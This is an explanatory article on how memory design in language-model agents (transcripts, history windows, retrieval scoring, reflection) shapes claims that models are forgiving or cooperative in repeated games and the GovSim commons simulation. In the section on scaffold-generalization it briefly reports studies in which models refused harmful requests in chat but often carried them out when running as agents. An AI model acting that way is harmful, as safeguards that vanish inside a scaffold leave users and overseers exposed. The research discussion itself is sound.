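# Memory Ablations and Reporting Standards in Multi-Agent Cooperation Studies

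## What memory is in a language-model agent, and what a claim about disposition says

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and turns its text replies into actions. Since about 2023, researchers have placed such agents in the games that economists use to study cooperation between people. They often describe the results in terms of character, calling one model forgiving, another vengeful and another ruthless. Experimenters also design the agents' memories, and the designs vary a good deal between studies. A memory ablation removes part of an agent's memory to find out how much its behaviour depends on that part.

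Two studies show the problem. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects (betrays the other for a larger payoff). When one opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and the researchers called the model "rather unforgiving". Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran 100-round games of the same kind with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and Llama 2, Meta's open model. They found both models "especially forgiving" as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time.

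The two studies gave their agents different memories. Akata and colleagues put the whole history into every prompt, so the single defection stayed in view until the game ended. Fontana and colleagues showed only the latest ten rounds, along with running point totals, so a defection dropped out of the record ten rounds after it happened. Each kind of memory could plausibly favour the character that the study reported. The studies also differ in their opponents, which moved at random in *Nicer Than Humans*, and in how they measured forgiveness. Both tested Llama 2, but the "unforgiving" verdict is about GPT-4. We can't tell from these two papers alone which difference explains the contrasting results.

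### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces it to a 1950 experiment in which Flood and Dresher had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The payoffs below are the classic ones, which *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) also uses. The row player's points come first.

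| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T, here 5), reward (R, 3), punishment (P, 1) and sucker's payoff (S, 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce a prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues used 10, 8, 5 and 0.

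Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can punish a defection later. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, and the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$. Steady cooperation earns $R/(1-\delta)$ on average, while defecting now earns $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when $\delta \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$, which is 0.5 for the payoffs in the table. The opponent can only punish a defection if it has some record of the past.

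It also fails when both sides know which round is the last. In the final round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both sides defect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The players in Akata and colleagues' game knew its length, and Akata and colleagues acknowledge that lasting defection can be optimal there. This alone makes it harder to interpret GPT-4's behaviour as a grudge.

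Later experiments also use other social dilemmas. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally, so a player does best by contributing nothing while the others contribute. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives more than was sent and decides how much to send back. In a common-resource game, several users draw on a stock, such as fish in a lake, that regrows only if they leave enough of it. Researchers usually summarize play with the cooperation rate, the share of moves across all agents and rounds that are cooperative.

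### What a model keeps between calls

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, that takes a prompt and returns an answer without changing the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise says that the service is stateless by default and that developers send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store a conversation so that developers needn't resend it, but the model still works from the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills for it as input.

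Whatever an agent "remembers" is text that a program put into its prompt. That program, with its prompts, tools and memory, is the scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness). Anthropic tells developers that they can write the model's earlier replies themselves, so an experimenter can put a false history in the prompt.

### One round, step by step

Take an agent in round 30 of a prisoner's dilemma, with a scaffold that has every common memory component.

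1. The game program compares the two moves. The agent cooperated and the opponent defected, so the agent gets 0 points and the opponent gets 5.
2. The scaffold stores a record of the event, perhaps "Round 30: you cooperated, the other player defected." It could also write "the other player betrayed you", and that choice of words is already part of the memory design.
3. Before round 31, the scaffold retrieves some of the stored records. It may take all of them, the newest, or those that score highest on some formula.
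4. If the history has grown too long, the scaffold asks a model to compress the older rounds, and the shorter text replaces the original. This is summarization.
5. From time to time the scaffold asks the model for general conclusions from past events, such as "this player takes advantage of me", and stores them for later prompts. This is reflection.
6. The scaffold assembles the prompt from the rules, the payoffs, the goal, the selected memories and the question.
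7. The model replies, the scaffold reads a move out of the reply, and the cycle starts again.

Many agents in published games don't use summarization or reflection. An agent's memory configuration is the full set of choices about what it stores, retrieves, summarizes and sees when it acts.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put the moment of action into a formula:

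$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $I$ for the fixed instructions, $o_t$ for the agent's current observation, $M$ for everything in storage, and $m_t$ for the part of $M$ that reaches the prompt. A record of a defection can stay in $M$ for a thousand rounds without affecting what the agent does if retrieval never includes it in $m_t$.

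Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, adds the other half of the cycle, a rule that updates the store after each action. One bad entry can do damage for many steps because memory shapes the decisions that determine what is stored next. In a game, the opponent is also part of this loop, since its reaction to the agent's move becomes the agent's next memory. A researcher who records only the moves sees the combined effect of the model, the instructions, the retrieval rule and the update rule.

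### The main memory designs

The simplest design is the full transcript. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, call their version prompt-chaining. After each round, the program appends the result to the text and submits it all again. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) instead passes the earlier turns as chat messages. In that format, a model's past moves normally appear as its own previous replies, whereas a transcript reports them in text the model did not write. The two formats may therefore not be equivalent, even when they contain the same moves.

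A second common design shows the model the last *k* rounds, where *k* is the history window. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied *k* from 0 to 80 in games of up to 500 rounds. Fontana and colleagues chose their window by testing several sizes against an opponent that always defects, reasoning that a model with enough information should end up defecting too. This is a sensible check of comprehension, but it means the researchers chose the window partly on the basis of the models' behaviour, then used that window to measure behaviour.

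Even a plain window can be hard to determine from a paper. Payne and Alloui-Cros say both that agents received up to 20 prior moves and that they received the complete history with the current opponent. If "20 moves" means 20 rounds, the two descriptions agree for most matches. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, only about one match in nine lasts long enough for the limit to matter. If "20 moves" means ten rounds of two moves each, the limit matters far more often.

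Retrieval by score comes from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a simulated town of 25 characters on GPT-3.5. Each character has a memory stream, a time-stamped list of observations in plain language. When the character needs to act, the scaffold scores every memory:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

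The scaffold multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory, so the score halves in a little under six game days. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10; it gave cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation, which the scaffold computes from numerical representations of the two texts. Park and colleagues rescaled each component to run from 0 to 1 and set all three weights to 1. The scaffold then puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

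Suppose a character is about to meet a neighbour who cheated it two weeks ago and greeted it this morning. Using invented numbers, the cheating might score 0.1 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.8 for relevance, a total of 1.8. The greeting might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.6, a total of 1.7. The cheating ranks higher, and retrieving it resets its recency, so it will rank even higher next time. An observer could easily describe this character as resentful.

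The architecture also includes reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day, the scaffold shows the model its 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient questions that can be answered from them. It retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for five insights with the evidence for each, and stores the insights in the same stream. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asks Klaus, a student, to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. With raw observations alone, he picks the dorm neighbour he runs into most often. When the same model also has reflections recording that he and Maria both care about research, Klaus picks Maria.

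This design is still in use. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme, and *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same sequence of storing, retrieving, reflecting and planning for agents that host and attend social events.

A running summary replaces old history with a short digest, which the scaffold rewrites as the history grows. Du warns of "summarization drift", in which each pass drops rare details and, after several passes, the agent has a generic version of its past. In a long game, a single early defection could vanish this way, or it could survive as a label such as "unreliable" after the summary has lost the rounds that would qualify it. Park and colleagues reported that summarizing everything a character had experienced produced uninformative answers.

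Finally, an agent can write notes to itself. Some scaffolds give the model commands for saving and searching text and let it decide when to use them; coding agents keep memory files this way. In Reflexion, the model writes a post-mortem after an attempt, and the scaffold adds it to the next prompt. Unlike transcripts, notes, reflections and most summaries are written by the model. Its habits therefore affect its behaviour through both what it records and how it responds to the record.

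### What it means to credit a model with a disposition

"GPT-4 is unforgiving" predicts what the model would do in other experiments, while "GPT-4 never cooperated again after one defection" describes what happened in one. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis rejects the simple analysis of claims about dispositions, which holds that a thing has a disposition if it would give a certain response to a certain stimulus. On that analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a man is irascible if he would become angry when provoked. Lewis objects that dispositions come and go, and that the stimulus itself can change them. This is routine for an agent with memory, because a defection provokes the agent and also adds a line to its memory store, so three rounds later it is working from different text.

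In research on agents, a disposition is a stable tendency attributed to a model, such as forgiving or retaliating, that should appear across reasonable settings. A claim about disposition therefore implies that the tendency would survive changes that shouldn't matter, and that it comes from the model rather than the scaffold. Akata and colleagues varied the order and names of the options, whether payoffs were points, dollars or coins, and the cover story, and they also tried longer games. GPT-4 remained reluctant to forgive across these changes, though it did start cooperating again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The checks they list don't include changing how much of the past the model could see, so they support a claim that the tendency survives changes in wording more than a claim that it survives changes in memory.

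Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the models have "strategic fingerprints". They describe Google's Gemini models as ruthless, OpenAI's as highly cooperative, and Anthropic's Claude as the most forgiving. All the models received identical prompts and had no memory beyond the match record. The results are decent evidence that the models differ under that configuration, although Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament condition only once and didn't set the same sampling temperature (the randomness of the replies) for every model. The results don't show whether the models would keep the same order if their memory were a running summary instead.

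Work outside games gives some reason to doubt that a model's disposition holds across contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranked nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts, and no single ranking held across all five. About a fifth of the variance was an interaction effect, meaning that it depended on which model was paired with which context. For anger, the share was 41%. When the interaction is that large, a claim such as "model A is angrier than model B" can't be assessed unless it specifies the context.

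*EigenBench* (2025), however, took its results as a sign that dispositions do persist. It combined five models with five persona prompts and found that the persona explained 79% of the variance in scores and the model 21%. That split depends heavily on how different the personas are, and two of them, a utilitarian and a taoist, are quite different. *Machine individuality* (2026), which separates stable differences between models from response bias and noise, puts the idiosyncratic part at 17% on average. Models probably do have modest tendencies of their own, but these figures don't come from repeated games. Finding out how changes in memory affect those tendencies would take a separate experiment.

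### Ablation

An ablation removes or disables one component of a system, with the rest unchanged, to see what it contributed. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) attributes this sense of the term to Allen Newell and notes that researchers often run ablations to justify a module they have already decided to add. Park and colleagues ablated their architecture to see what its parts contributed to believable behaviour. The same method can test a claim about disposition. If an agent holds a grudge, a researcher can keep the model and remove reflection. If the grudge disappears, it depended on reflection, at least in that setup. The researcher can also keep the memory configuration and change the model.

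Both tests can change more than one thing at once. Removing reflections also shortens the prompt or makes room for other memories. One remedy is content replacement, which keeps the length of the visible record fixed while changing its content. Swapping models also changes the memories if each model writes its own summaries, because two agents with the same memory configuration will soon have different records of the past.

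Removing all of an agent's memory just creates another memory configuration, and a rather unusual one, so the agent's behaviour there doesn't reveal the model's real character. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent with no history can't reciprocate, because every round looks like the first and it can't tell a partner that has cooperated from one that has defected.

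## How one decision rule behaves differently under different memory

An agent can look generous with one memory and vengeful with another while following the same decision rule. A simple example is the rule "cooperate unless the visible record contains a defection by the other player", where the record covers that player's last *k* moves and *k* is the history window.

With *k* = 0, the agent sees nothing and always cooperates. With *k* = 1, it copies the other player's last move (tit-for-tat). With a full record, it cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the game (grim trigger).

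Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and the partner follows a script, cooperating in every round except round 3. The agent defects in every round where it can still see round 3. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Window | Agent's moves, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Agent's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | CCCCCCCCCC | all C | 100% |
| *k* = 1 | CCCDCCCCCC | all C | 95% |
| *k* = 5 | CCCDDDDDCC | all C | 75% |
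| Full | CCCDDDDDDD | all D | 15% |

The rule is the same in every row, but someone who saw only the moves might call the first agent naive and the last one unforgiving.

The numbers change when the partner reacts. Suppose two agents, A and B, use the rule with the same memory window, and A defects by mistake in round 3.

| Window | A's moves, rounds 1–8 | B's moves, rounds 1–8 | Joint cooperation, 20 rounds |
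|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | CCDCCCCC | CCCCCCCC | 97.5% |
| *k* = 1 | CCDCDCDC | CCCDCDCD | 55% |
| *k* = 2 or more | CCDCDDDD | CCCDDDDD | 15% |

With *k* = 1, B punishes A in round 4, A retaliates in round 5, and they alternate until the end. Every round from the third onward contains exactly one defection, so 18 of the 40 moves are defections. With *k* = 2, in round 5 B is still punishing the mistake when A starts to retaliate. From then on both defect, because each always has a recent defection in its window. A longer window produces the same moves.

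The effect of memory length depends on the opponent. Against a copy of itself, an agent with a two-round window does as badly as one with a full record, but the two-round agent cooperates 90% of the time with the scripted partner, compared with 15% for the full-record agent. Experiments that pair copies of one model could easily fail to show a difference that appears with a scripted partner.

### What the agent's own moves add

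The rule above depends only on the other player's moves, but most transcripts also include the agent's own moves, which makes more strategies possible. Theorists describe a memory-one strategy, which uses only the previous round, by the four probabilities that the player cooperates after both players cooperated, after only the other defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives the standard examples: tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its move after a good payoff and changes it after a poor one.

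*Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* notes that grim trigger also fits into one round of memory. Its vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). After the partner defects, the agent defects, and from then on its own last defection is enough to keep it defecting, even when the partner's original defection is no longer in memory.

Running the same two 20-round tests on these strategies gives quite different pictures:

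| Strategy, one-round memory | Against the scripted partner | Two copies, one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 95% | 55% |
| Grim trigger | 15% | 12.5% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 15% | 92.5% |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover quickly from a mistake, because both defect in the next round, both score poorly, and both switch back to cooperating. But against a scripted partner who keeps cooperating, defection keeps scoring well, so the same player keeps defecting. In Akata and colleagues' test of GPT-4, a win-stay, lose-shift player that opened with cooperation would have made the same moves as a player that never forgives a defection. The memory window was the same for all three strategies here, so memory length alone doesn't determine behaviour either.

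### What one memory setting can't identify

A quantity is "identified", in the economist's sense, if the data could in principle settle its value. Take a family of rules that punish a defection for *j* rounds and then forgive it, where a small *j* means a forgiving rule. If the agent reacts only to the other player's moves, and the partner defects once, its retaliation lasts

$$r = \min(j, k)$$

rounds, provided the game goes on long enough. Five rounds of retaliation could come from a fairly forgiving rule (*j* = 5) with a full record, or from a rule that never forgives with a five-round window. Repeating the experiment at those settings won't separate them, however many runs the researcher pays for. Giving both agents a full record will, since only the forgiving one goes back to cooperating.

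The formula also shows when a single memory setting is informative. If an agent resumes cooperation while the defection is still in view, it has in some sense forgiven the defection. If it resumes just as the defection drops out of view, the researcher learns only that *j* is at least *k*. Akata and colleagues' game stopped after ten rounds, so it could establish at most that GPT-4's retaliation lasts nine rounds or more. In Fontana and colleagues' games, a return to cooperation after a defection had left the ten-round window wouldn't be good evidence of forgiveness.

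More generally, behaviour $B$ is a function of three things:

$$B = f(\theta, \mu, E)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $\mu$ the memory configuration, and $E$ the environment, which includes the game, the instructions and the opponents. Changing only $\mu$ shows how much the behaviour depends on memory for that model in that game. Changing only $\theta$ shows whether models differ under one particular memory configuration. Changing $E$, as with the scripted partner and the copy above, helps identify which rule the agent follows.

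Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point can still mislead. Model A might forgive more readily than model B with a ten-round window but less readily with a full transcript. Detecting this reversal requires a crossed design, which runs every model under every memory configuration.

The worked example also simplifies the problem by holding the rule fixed. A language model might follow a different rule when its prompt is long. If its behaviour changes with the memory window, the researcher knows that memory mattered, but not whether the model applied the same rule to different evidence or changed the rule.

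Strategies can still be inferred from play. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people state their strategies and then checked whether statistical methods could recover them from round-by-round choices. The methods worked fairly well under some conditions. Most people had chosen always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. But tit-for-tat and grim trigger are the same rule, applied with *k* = 1 and with a full record respectively, so an experimenter who also sets the agent's window must work out whether its play reflects the rule or the window.

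### What theory says about longer memory

One well-known result seems to make memory length unimportant. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player gains no advantage from remembering more than its opponent when the same game repeats indefinitely. Suppose X remembers only the recent history $H_0$, while Y also remembers older events $H_1$. X can't react to $H_1$. Y's choices can therefore be averaged over the older histories that accompany each recent one:

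$$P(y \mid H_0) = \sum_{H_1} P(y \mid H_0, H_1)\, P(H_1 \mid H_0)$$

The result is a short-memory strategy that gives both players the same average scores as Y's original.

Long-run averages against a short-memory opponent therefore can't show that Y has a long memory, although the order of its moves might. The equivalent short-memory strategy can also change with the opponent, because its averaging weights come from actual play.

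But the theorem compares Y's strategy with a specially constructed substitute, so it doesn't imply that an agent will behave the same when its memory is lengthened. In the example above, increasing the number of visible rounds from one to two cut joint cooperation from 55% to 15%.

The result also doesn't settle what happens in a population. Press and Dyson also found "zero-determinant" strategies, some of which fix the opponent's average score whatever the opponent does. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) tested one that holds every opponent to 2 points a round, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It beats win-stay, lose-shift in direct play by about 2.45 to 2. But its copies also hold each other to 2, while win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 from each other and take over the population. A zero-determinant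 player could do better if it recognized its own kind, from a tag or from replies to probing moves, and cooperated with them. Probing requires some memory of the replies, so extra memory can still be useful.

Longer memory can also make punishment gentler. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which a player pays a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. They asked when a strategy that counts the partner's defections in the last *n* rounds can sustain full cooperation without giving the partner a reason to deviate. Such a strategy must cooperate when the count is zero, and each defection counted must lower its probability of cooperating by at least $c/(nb)$.

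If the benefit is twice the cost, a player with one round of memory must cut its probability of cooperating by at least 50 percentage points after a defection. With ten rounds of memory, a cut of 5 points is enough, but it lasts for ten rounds, so the minimum total punishment is the same. The rule at the start of this section instead defects with certainty for as long as a single defection is visible, so a longer window makes it much harsher.

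When Glynatsi and colleagues let strategies evolve in simulated populations, longer memory led to more cooperation, though the gain was smaller for strategies that only counted defections. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found a similar benefit on social networks, but it depended on the relationship being likely to continue, because short games don't generate enough history to use. For deterministic strategies that react only to the partner's last move, any error rate above zero removed the advantage of repetition, which fits the endless alternation between two tit-for-tat players after a mistake.

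In Nowak's simulations, populations of 1,000 players who remembered two rounds reached the maximum payoff in all four types of social dilemma he studied. Populations that remembered one round usually failed to reach it in snowdrift games, where a player's best move is the opposite of the other player's.

These models let a population search for strategies that use memory well, so their results are evidence about how much cooperation a longer memory allows. A language model's tendencies come from its training and may be poorly suited to a long record.

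### What people do with more or less memory

This is hard to test on people, because an experimenter can't set a person's memory and people forget. A review titled *Reciprocity* cites laboratory work in which people made errors more than 20% of the time when they had to keep track of ten partners over several rounds.

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divided 368 students into 46 groups of eight and had them play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, the program paired each student with a random, unnamed member of their group, so students couldn't track a partner on their own. The screen showed what the two had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings, depending on the session. Since a given pair met about once every seven rounds, a record of two meetings reached back roughly 14 rounds.

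Cooperation began near 50% in every session. It fell to about 10% among students who saw no record, but recovered among those who did see a record. Over the last 70 rounds analysed, it was highest, at about 60%, among students who saw two meetings. Ma and colleagues report that this was significantly higher than with zero and four meetings, but they don't report the same for one or three. The evidence that two is the optimum is therefore weaker than the evidence that some memory is better than none.

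Ma and colleagues also looked at why longer records might hurt. Students who saw a longer run of mutual cooperation were less likely to break it. But after a record of nothing but defection, students who saw only one meeting were significantly more likely to return to cooperation than those who saw two or more. Longer memory seems to have stabilized both cooperation and defection.

To capture this, the researchers proposed that a conditional cooperator cooperates with probability

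$$P = \left(\frac{n_C}{L}\right)^{\alpha L}(1-\sigma^L)$$

where $L$ is the number of meetings shown and $n_C$ is how many times the partner cooperated in them. With their fitted values ($\alpha \approx 0.097$, $\sigma \approx 0.300$), going from two visible meetings to four raises the probability from 91% to 99% after a spotless record. If the partner cooperated only half the time, it lowers the probability from 80% to 76%. The formula is a reasonable description of the two opposing effects, but Ma and colleagues fitted it to a handful of session averages, which many other formulas could presumably match.

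Liu and colleagues, who varied the window in language models, cite this experiment as evidence that people with excessively long memory hold grudges. This somewhat overstates the result, since the longest record covered four meetings.

People can also use a longer record to be lenient. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran repeated games in which a player's actual move sometimes differed from the intended one. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies didn't retaliate after a first defection. A player who waits for a second defection in a row needs to remember at least two rounds.

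The students' behaviour without a record is perhaps the most useful comparison for ablation studies. Removing memory made the rule at the start of this section cooperate more, reaching 100% at *k* = 0, whereas the students cooperated less and ended up near 10%. The result of an ablation therefore depends on what the decision-maker does when it has no evidence about its partner. The students could still remember how the group as a whole had treated them, which a language model with an empty history can't do.

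### Whether the model or the agent has the disposition

If memory can change behaviour this much, one could argue that only the whole agent, not the model, can be forgiving, because only the whole agent plays the game.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make a related argument about safety tests in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. Many such tests describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. Using the answers to predict an agent's behaviour requires what they call "scaffold-generalization", the assumption that a model's answers carry over to what it does inside a scaffold. They give four reasons to doubt this. An agent receives long, messy inputs instead of a short description. It builds up complex actions instead of picking an option, and it gets feedback from its surroundings. Its scaffold also changes how the model processes information,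 by prompting it to plan and supplying memories. An agent's state therefore depends on the path it has taken.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's most relevant evidence comes from studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out when running as agents. Some of their other evidence is less persuasive here. For instance, they cite a scaffold that raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but a model's ability can improve without changing how it treats others. They call their case preliminary and say the question is empirical.

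Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument doesn't directly undermine the game studies, whose agents already have scaffolds and make actual moves. The harder inference is generalising those studies' results from one scaffold to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young touch on this when they note that different scaffolds for the same model often produce different behaviour, and that outside developers can put a model into scaffolds its maker has never seen.

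A model can still have a disposition that stays the same when its memory changes. The four agents in the first table behaved very differently, but each defects whenever its memory window contains a defection. This rule describes how the model responds to a record, and it holds for every window length. Words like "vengeful" usually describe the pattern over a whole game, which the rule and the memory produce together. It therefore seems fair to attribute the response to the model and the pattern to the agent.

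It is unclear whether real models have responses this stable. If small changes in the length or wording of the record changed how a model treats a defection, a short description of the model would be little help in predicting its behavior, and the objection would be right in practice. But if several models kept the same order, from most to least forgiving, across very different memory configurations, that would be good evidence that the differences in forgiveness come from the models.

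Attributing everything to the whole agent is also a problem, because a developer who doubles the history window has then built a new agent and can't use earlier experiments to predict its behavior. A more useful claim specifies both the model and the memory condition, for example that GPT-4 kept defecting for at least nine rounds while a single defection remained in its history window. Another researcher can then change the window and test whether the claim still holds.

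## Sustainability and social order credited to models in simulated societies

Studies of whole simulated societies rarely tie their claims to a memory condition. A researcher gives every agent in a small society the same model, runs the society for days or simulated months, and compares it with societies built on other models. If one society survives and another collapses, it's natural to conclude that the survivors' model is more cooperative.

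Memory can affect the outcome more in a simulated society than in a two-player game, because each agent remembers conversations, promises and grudges, and wrote much of that record itself. The main experiments on two platforms, GovSim (2024) and Emergence World (2026), gave every model the same memory software and never removed part of it.

### GovSim's rules and memory

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim to test whether language-model agents can share a natural resource without destroying it. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, a "mayor" announces what everyone took, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If $h_t$ is the stock at the start of a month and $R_t$ the total catch, the next month starts with

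$$h_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\ 2(h_t - R_t)\big)$$

The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most twelve months. With a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Small excesses deplete the lake quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the group would take in the third month. Two other versions, with shepherds on a pasture and factory owners on a river, use the same arithmetic.

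The agents run on an adapted version of the 2023 *Generative Agents* architecture. When an agent decides on a catch, its prompt contains the rules, the date and a list of dated "key memories". The simulation supplies some of these memories, such as the stock and the agent's own last catch, and the agent writes others. After each discussion, the model rereads the conversation and records, from the agent's perspective, anything the agent needs to remember for planning. A reflection prompt then instructs the model to derive high-level insights from the numbered memories.

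One sample memory in the published prompts records that the community agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person. The agents talk after fishing, so an agreement can affect the next catch only if some trace of it reaches the next prompt. In these prompts, that trace is the agent's own note. If the agent writes only that everyone wants a healthy lake, it has no specific limit to follow the next month, even if it agreed to one in the conversation.

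### What the survival results say about the models

Piatti and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2024, running each model five times in each version. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all twelve months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
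| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| The other 11 models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models' sustainability ranking in the final column changes with the cover story. Claude 3 Opus did best with the pasture but exhausted the river in the first month of every run. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in all five runs with fish and in none of the five with sheep, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. These results cast doubt on any general claim that one of these models is sustainable, even though the memory design was the same throughout.

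Memory also can't explain most of the total failures. Seven of the eleven models at the bottom of the table emptied the resource in the first month of every run. At that point an agent had a single memory, the size of the stock, and had not written a note, formed a reflection or spoken to anyone, so removing reflection would have changed nothing. Their failure is reasonably good evidence about how the models respond to GovSim's opening prompt.

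Survival time may reflect ability more than disposition, though, because an agent that can't work out a sustainable catch may destroy the lake while trying to preserve it. Piatti and colleagues also gave the models short reasoning problems outside the simulation. Accuracy at working out a sustainable catch, when the model had to form its own belief about what others would take, accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models.

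The memory design matters more for the models that got past the first month, because from then on they were acting partly on their own notes. GPT-4o may have lasted longer than Qwen-110B because it was more inclined to restrain itself or because it wrote more useful notes about what the group had agreed, and the survival figures are compatible with both explanations.

### The parts of GovSim that changed

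Piatti and colleagues ablated communication by removing the discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time. They report that agents without discussion overused the resource by 22%, and conclude that communication is critical for cooperation.

But removing the discussion presumably also removes every memory that comes from it, including the note about the agreed limit. A test that let agents talk but stopped them from storing notes about the conversation would help separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of the written record.

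Another experiment added a line to each agent's memory giving the sustainable amount and explaining that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than that. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody did that?" Universalization lengthened survival by four months on average. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B went from surviving none of their runs to surviving all of them.

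Adding one line reversed the result for these three models. This is strong evidence that the outcome depends on what is in the agent's context, but weaker evidence of moral reasoning, because the line also supplies the arithmetic. In the pasture scenario, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral still failed every run.

In a further test with GPT-4o, a newcomer joined four agents that had already spent three months together, and overall survival fell from 53% to 33%. The newcomer hadn't seen the earlier history, but it had also been told to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish remained. The drop could come entirely from those instructions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of missing memory.

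### Reproductions and variants

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, three runs per setup, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the original claims about model scale and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. They also tested universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction. Older models benefited most from explicit limits, which fits the suspicion that the original hint worked partly by supplying the number.

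Curvo and colleagues kept GovSim's standard configuration, so their agreement with the original shows that the result is repeatable under that configuration. Whether it would hold under another memory design is a separate matter. Their additions are more informative about disposition:

- GPT-4o-mini exhausted the lake in the first month. With the universalization line, it survived all twelve.
- In a version where housemates must remove rubbish instead of sharing fish, GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had failed in the fishery lasted the year. Curvo and colleagues describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent.
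- Translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference to the three models they tried.
- One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much at first, then cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived. With four GPT-4-turbo agents as companions it also cut back, but the lake lasted less than four months on average.

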